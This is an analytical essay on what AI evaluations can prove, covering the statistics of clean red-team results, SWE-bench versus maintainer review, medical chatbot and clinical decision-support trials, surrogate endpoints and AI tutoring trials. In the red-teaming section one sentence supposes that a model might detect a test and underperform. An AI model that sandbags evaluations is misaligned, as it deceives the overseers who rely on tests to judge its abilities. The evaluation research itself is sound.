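Safety claims often depend on a failure to find harmful behavior. For example, a developer might send a model several hundred harmful requests, see no harmful answers, and report this as evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculates how much evidence such a null result provides.

The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a worrying one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s. If each prompt is an independent trial, a model with harm rate p gets through n prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)^n. Dividing that probability for the worrying rate by the same probability for the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio:

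[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the model has the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and gives no harmful answers. This result would occur 59% of the time if its rate of harmful answers were a worrying 0.1%, and 77% of the time if it were an acceptable 0.05%, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the chance of the worrying one only from 50% to about 44%.

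The same test is much more informative about common harms. With a worrying rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability that the worrying rate is the true one falls from 50% to about 7%. The table shows how many prompts, all without a harmful answer, different standards of evidence require. The acceptable rate is always half the worrying one.

| Worrying harm rate | To halve the odds of the worrying rate | To keep the chance of a clean result at that rate below 5% | To cut the odds tenfold |
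|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is big enough for every entry in the first row but for none below it. The figures rise about tenfold from row to row because the number of prompts needed to halve the odds is roughly 1.4 divided by the harm rate. Kaur assumes that testers could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. On that assumption, no clean result can halve the odds if the harm rate of concern is below about 1 in 72,000. At that rate, a service that received ten million such requests a day would still give about 140 harmful answers daily. A richer tester could lower that limit, but some rates would always be too low for the test to detect.

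With no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish this upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harm.

How to interpret a single harmful answer depends on the claim being tested. If exactly one of the 520 prompts gets a harmful answer, that shows that the model can produce them. But if the question is whether the model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, the same result is evidence for 0.5%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five.

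### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the prompts as independent, and in practice they often are not. Benchmark designers tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. That is still enough to halve the odds at a 1% rate, but no longer enough to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation.

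The prompts must also come from the conditions in which people will use the model. A model might refuse every request in an English-language test but comply with the same requests in another language. Unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use, we can't infer any upper limit on the harm rate in use from a clean result. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, most of those queries were ordinary, while a safety benchmark is supposed to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

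A more discriminating test can provide evidence that a longer one cannot. Suppose a team of skilled testers would get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold (0.1/0.9 = 1/9). A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test would very probably have succeeded if the model had it. To know that, testers have to try their method on a model that they know has the ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report the result. Even then, the measured success rate is too optimistic if the new model detects the test and underperforms.

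### When people disagree about quality

The standard has been clear in the examples so far, even where checking was slow, but whether code is good is partly a matter of judgement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In an actual project, the people who maintain the code would review the change before accepting it.

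METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI and 47 written by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

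The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under automated testing. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

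Automated tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this can happen because programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change. METR found little sign of this in a small check. Of 27 problems where the tests had rejected a model's solution, the maintainers thought the rejection was wrong in only one.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

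A maintainer's verdict is still task evidence, but the 68% figure shows that competent reviewers disagree about which code is good enough. Anyone who claims that a model writes "good code" therefore has to specify whose standard they are using. A company can apply its own standard by having its programmers review a sample of changes without knowing who wrote them. The sample can include some human-written changes to show how often the programmers would reject those too.

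## From a correct answer to a better outcome

When someone asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom, a good answer leads to a better result only if five things happen:

1. The user supplies the facts that matter.
2. The model gives good advice.
3. The user recognises the good advice.
4. The user acts on it.
5. The action changes what happens to the patient.

A typical medical benchmark tests only whether the model gives good advice. The question already contains the facts, and nobody has to act on the answer.

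Small losses add up across the steps. The chance that all five steps succeed is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of those chances is 90%, the product is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Improving the model's advice from 90% to 99% raises that only to 65%. The benefit to patients is even smaller, because some of them would have done the right thing, or recovered, without the chatbot.

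### The Oxford study

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which followed this chain as far as the user's decision about where to seek care. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

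Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group and use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses between August and October 2024.

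The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than any of the chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
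| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in each user's final answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model picks the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

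Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions on its own. In conversation it mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users listed the fewest. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a buyer who chose among these three models by how they scored on their own would have had little idea which would serve users best.

### Where the answers got lost

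The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios when working alone and in about 69% when talking to a user. After those conversations, users listed a relevant condition in at most 34% of scenarios.

Much of the drop from 95 to 69 came from missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person with gallstone symptoms did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

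Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what patients first say and a usable description of the case. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An exam question skips this work because, as *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out, a clinician has assembled the case before the model receives it.

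The models also made mistakes. One gave a user in the UK part of an American phone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency line. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail.

It is not always clear whether the user or the model was at fault. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, all signs of a bleed around the brain. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second user had left out how suddenly the headache began, which was important, but a doctor would have asked about it.

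The drop from 69 to 34 happened after a relevant condition had appeared on the user's screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Some relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

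A patient with a bleed around the brain needs to reach a hospital, and can do so without knowing what is wrong. Choosing the right care is therefore a more important measure than naming the condition, and accuracy on it fell less between the models alone and the people using them. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

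The participants were not ill, so the study could not measure whether anyone's health improved. Real patients might describe their own pain more fully than the participants described pain they had read about, or they might be too frightened to think clearly. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written scenarios leave out this stress.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much the chatbots helped. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they chose the right level of care no more often and named fewer relevant conditions.

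### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer would save a lot of time if a cheaper test could predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The models answered 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, chosen to cover the same conditions as the ten scenarios. They usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. But their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well people did on the matching scenario with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

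The other test replaced the participants with a model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario and chatted with each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. Unlike exam questions, this test includes back-and-forth. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well below the rate for the models alone but far above that for real users. They chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, about as often as the models did alone.

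The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. They were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. When they did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the level of care, people did only 2 to 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the same difference corresponded to people doing about the same or slightly worse.

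These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. A newer model with better instructions might imitate patients more faithfully, but someone would have to compare it with real patients to find out. Until someone has done that comparison for a similar task, a developer can't use simulated users in place of testing with people.

### AI Consult and clinical errors

Clinicians should find it easier than the public to supply the right facts and recognise good advice. AI Consult, a tool used at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, is the best-studied example of a model advising clinicians. It reviews the electronic record each time a clinician finishes a section and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that clinicians must acknowledge before going on, though they can then ignore the advice. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click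 a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of the tool that ran from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have it. The study gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

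Diagnostic and treatment errors fell, as did errors in taking the patient's history (by 32%) and in ordering tests (by 10%). The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the panel found such errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

The panel judged written records, not the visits themselves. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Longer notes are less likely to explain why these clinicians also prescribed the wrong medicines less often. The doctors on the panel disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error, even after training.

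Errors in history-taking and ordering tests fell from the start, by 17% and 14% in the first month. Diagnosis and treatment improved clearly only after Penda worked on getting clinicians to use the tool. At first, clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same proportion as in the control group, where the tool ran silently. Penda then fixed technical faults, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), published by OpenAI, which funded the study and supplied the model, concludes that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor".

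Evidence about the patients was much weaker. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Seeking care elsewhere was a misleading sign of poor treatment, because patients were less likely to do so if the panel thought their medicines were inappropriate (7.9%) than if it thought they were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they wanted.

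A correct answer from the model may not lead to a better outcome. One infant who died had arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels, and the tool issued several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen. Early in the rollout, when this happened, warnings did not always appear on screen, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

### The trial of patient outcomes

The follow-up trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in.

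The main outcome, treatment failure, included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and death. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are closer to process measures. The doctors who decided which cases counted as failures did not know whether the clinician had used the tool.

As in the earlier study, the clinicians' records improved. Reviewers read 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Treatment plans and the completeness of the notes improved similarly. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group.

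The trial also did not detect any improvement in how often clinicians with the tool used antibiotics correctly for fever, started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. The numbers were small for some of these decisions, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

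### How often clinicians followed the advice

Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

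As in the Oxford study, users lost much of the value of mostly good advice. But "partly" could include clinicians who followed the most important advice. For example, one who changed the prescription but did not order a suggested test might have done the part that mattered.

The trial did not test whether the tool would have helped patients if clinicians had followed its advice, because it introduced no extra incentives to do so. Agweyu and colleagues regard that as a strength, since the results show what a clinic can expect under ordinary conditions. Stronger encouragement might improve the results, but it could also lead clinicians to follow the 4% of warnings that were bad.

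### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw odds ratio of 1.08 slightly favours the control group, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their figures for each clinic suggest a reason.

Because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the control group. For the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw difference between the groups partly reflects which clinics the patients attended.

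This can reverse a result. Suppose, for example, that the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, from 3% to 2.4% at the one with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at the one with healthier patients.

| | Sicker clinic | Healthier clinic | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |
| Without the tool | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 70 of 5,000 (1.4%) |

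The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because most of the patients in the tool group attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. Confirming it would require the number of failures at each clinic.

The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians. On average, each clinician saw about 90 patients and had about two treatment failures, so a few clinicians with unusually many failures could shift the raw total.

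The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it conflicts with the raw figure less than it seems to. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 1.43, and the adjusted interval is 0.55 to 1.08. Both intervals include no effect as well as reductions of 10% and 15%.

### What size of benefit remains possible

The researchers sized the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the adjusted interval, so a benefit that large is unlikely. A reduction of a tenth or a quarter is well inside the interval. The claim in the trial's summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. It would be more accurate to say that the trial did not show a reduction.

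A second analysis by Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. About 20 in every 1,000 control patients had a treatment failure, so 13 fewer would cut failures by more than half. A benefit that large is improbable in this analysis, but the range does not rule it out.

Halving treatment failure was a lot to expect. In the earlier study, the tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. To reduce failures from two per 100 patients to one, preventing an error would have had to avert a treatment failure about one time in seven. The trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients requires only about one in 14. Most errors in primary care probably aren't serious enough to cause a treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world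 primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes that many patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

A modest benefit could still be worth having, though the true benefit could also be zero. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, it would prevent 2,000 a year, for about $16,000 in model costs.

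The trial is even less informative about rare, serious events. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group went into hospital or died. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but detecting a modest difference between the groups could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Penda's clinicians and a third of the Oxford study's chatbot users had. Better medical knowledge alone would not have changed the Oxford results much. If the models had named a relevant condition in every scenario instead of in 94.9% of them, and the other losses had stayed in proportion, users' success rate would have risen from about 34% to 36%. A newer model could do more by handling the conversation better, for instance by asking for missing facts and making its main recommendation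 hard to overlook.

Most of the later evidence comes from testing models without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care for 77.3% of questions about breathing problems and too low a level for 4.7%. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* put OpenAI's consumer health tool through a harsher test, with 60 written cases in 16 versions each, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* adds that the tool tended to suggest less urgent care when the user played down the symptoms. This suggests that how people describe their symptoms still matters with newer systems, although clinicians, not patients, wrote the cases.

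*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that directly addressed the problem of missing facts. It was offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that guides people through preparing for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the assistant's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and its users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The survey came immediately after the conversation, so it could not show whether the appointments went better. The Oxford participants' enthusiasm for GPT-4o is also a reason not to assume that users who felt prepared actually were.

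Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the closest later counterpart to the Oxford study. The trial had 6,360 participants and was completed in July 2025. According to its registration details on Syfrah, it randomly assigned members of the public to use either the model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compared their judgements with their own first guesses, the model's judgements alone and doctors' judgements. This design can directly measure how much of a model's ability shows up in its users' judgements.

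Without such results for current models, it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Models now perform better when tested without users, but that was already the strongest part of the chain in 2024. Repeating the Oxford study would not be expensive by the standards of medical research. Participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The scenarios are public, but researchers would need to write some new ones because the originals may be in newer models' training data.

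## When an earlier measure can stand in for an outcome

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had several drugs that suppressed these beats, and they expected the drugs to save lives. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the drugs were bound to look successful if judged only by their effect on those beats.

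Journal Watch (1991) reported that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms caused most of the extra deaths, killing 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild irregular beats after a heart attack "does not improve survival and can increase mortality".

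The irregular beats were a surrogate, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Researchers use surrogates because the outcome may take years to appear or be so rare that a trial needs tens of thousands of people. Doctors had bridging evidence for this surrogate, a correlation with death and a plausible mechanism, but the surrogate still misled them.

### Prentice's criteria

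The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate while CAST was under way. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a measure as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Statisticians usually break this definition into four conditions, which *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) presents as a checklist. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the outcome, and P(Y | W) the distribution of outcomes among people who receive a given treatment.

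- P(Y | W) ≠ P(Y): the treatment affects the outcome.
- P(S | W) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the surrogate helps to predict the outcome.
- P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S): among people with the same value of the surrogate, outcomes do not depend on the treatment.

The last condition, the hardest to meet, requires the surrogate to capture every effect the treatment has on the outcome, good or bad. The heart drugs cannot have met it. If patients with few irregular beats had faced the same risk of death with or without a drug, suppressing the beats would have lowered the death rate.

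To check this condition, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, so somebody must already have run an outcome study. Even then, a small study may fail to detect a treatment effect that bypasses the surrogate. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values, such as alive or dead.

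Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but not in a trial of a pill to prevent the disease in people who keep smoking.

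Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many measures that would qualify. In one large American trial, participants who received help with their blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved on these measures more than the control group did, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. This may be because lowering a risk factor takes years to bring its full benefit and never quite makes up for the earlier damage.

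### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate values have better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. This can happen without any unusual biology, as a hypothetical school shows. Half the students are strong at mathematics and half are weak. They do practice problems and later sit an exam without help. The school then gives everyone a chatbot for the practice problems.

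| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, without AI | 80 | 75 |
| Weaker half, without AI | 40 | 50 |
| Average, without AI | 60 | 62.5 |
| Every student, with AI | 85 | 55 |

Among unaided students, 40 more points in practice go with 25 more in the exam, or 0.625 exam points for each practice point. The relation is

exam score = 25 + 0.625 × practice score

For a practice score of 85, the formula predicts an exam score of about 78.1, 15.6 points above the unaided average. The average exam score actually falls by 7.5 points, to 55, with the stronger students losing 20 points and the weaker ones gaining 5.

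The formula perfectly fits students who practice without AI, but it fails for those who practice with it, because their practice scores largely measure the chatbot's ability rather than their own. In Prentice's terms, two students with the same practice score have different exam prospects depending on whether they used AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about fifty classes. Students with ordinary chatbot access solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse on the test that followed. A third group used a version that gave hints and withheld answers. According to KQED's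 *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, these students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but their test scores were no different.

If the school had judged the tools by practice scores, it would have called both a success. It would also have been wrong about how much the hint-giving tutor helped, which raised practice scores more than the other tool did but had no detectable benefit on the test.

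### Checking a surrogate across several trials

One trial provides a single pair of effects, α on the surrogate and β on the outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) uses the ratio β/α to translate an effect on the surrogate into an effect on the outcome. In the invented school, the ratio is −7.5/25, or −0.3. Using it to predict the result of a new trial assumes that the ratio stays the same, which a single trial cannot test.

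Trial-level validation tests it by collecting pairs of effects from many trials and fitting a line:

βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

Here i labels the trial. If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial of a similar treatment is a good guide to the effect on the outcome. A correlation between individuals does not establish this. Students who do well in practice may nearly always do well in exams, even though the tools that raise practice scores the most do not improve exam results.

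The main obstacle is a shortage of trials. Statisticians sometimes address this by treating the centres in one trial as separate small trials. Molenberghs uses an eye study with 190 patients at 36 centres, where the outcome was patients' vision after a year. Some centres had only two patients, so the estimates for individual centres are very uncertain.

Trials of AI in education have begun to report both an earlier measure and the outcome it might stand in for. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave 75 of the 153 students in a course on mathematical proof earlier access to AI support. They scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but no better on a midterm that everyone took without AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a rule that defined mastery as three correct answers in a row. More students reached that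 target, but the rule by itself did not improve their results on a later test.

Measures of engagement can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools either immediately or a term later. Students' scores rose on exams, which they mostly sat on paper and under supervision, but engagement and course ratings did not detectably change.

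| Study | Earlier measure | Effect on the earlier measure | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice problems solved | +48% | −17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | Practice problems solved | +127% | No difference |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Homework score | +2.56 points (0.17 to 4.94) | −2.47 points (−5.60 to 0.66) |
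| Oreopoulos and colleagues, mastery rule | Three correct answers in a row | Increase | No improvement from the rule alone |
| Li and colleagues | Attendance, homework completion or time spent | −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20) | +0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) |

SD is standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Five comparisons of such different tools are too few to fit a useful line relating earlier measures to outcomes, but they do show that a developer cannot assume a gain in practice or homework will carry over to the exam, or that unchanged engagement means no learning.

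Students' own impressions are no more reliable as a measure of learning. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised test scores without changing how much students thought they knew.

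### Trials that measured learning directly

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also pools 14 earlier studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), so none of the above means that AI tutoring generally harms learning. A ban on giving answers is also not a reliable sign of a good tutor. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Test scores rose by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

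Two school trials from 2026 suggest that a tutor's effect depends heavily on how a school uses it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built lessons around Gemini's tutoring feature, with students working in pairs. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Scores rose by 0.258 SD (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Students who started stronger gained more.

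In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students in the chosen year groups used the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as one would expect from earlier studies of Khan Academy without the AI tutor.

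Both tutors coached well by the usual standards. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages, and Khanmigo was set up to withhold answers. The difference probably lies in what the students and teachers did. In Sierra Leone, the teacher led each session and the average class spent about 15 hours with Gemini. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A school district that measured adoption by the share of students who had tried the tutor would have reported that adoption was nearly universal.

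The two effects cannot be compared directly because the control groups differed. Many students in the Tennessee control group used other practice software, while the classes without Gemini in Sierra Leone continued with ordinary lessons. Neither trial can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the lessons or practice time that came with it.

Exam scores are also surrogates for later outcomes. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog points out that researchers report a gain of 0.2 SD in test scores when they want to know whether the children will find better jobs and escape poverty. An exam taken without AI is close to the outcome itself if the claim is that students learn more mathematics, but a claim about their adult lives also needs evidence linking exam scores to those later outcomes.

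### Combining several surrogates into an index

Waiting twenty years to see what students earn is rarely practical. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate such long-term effects from two sets of data. One comes from an experiment, and records who received the treatment and their short-term results. The other records short-term and long-term results for people outside the experiment, and need not say who was treated. From this second set, researchers estimate the surrogate index, the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results s and background characteristics x:

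μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treatment and control groups. In the simplest case, this means weighting each short-term effect by how strongly it predicts the outcome and adding the results. For example, suppose that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra mathematics point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1), or 4 percentage points.

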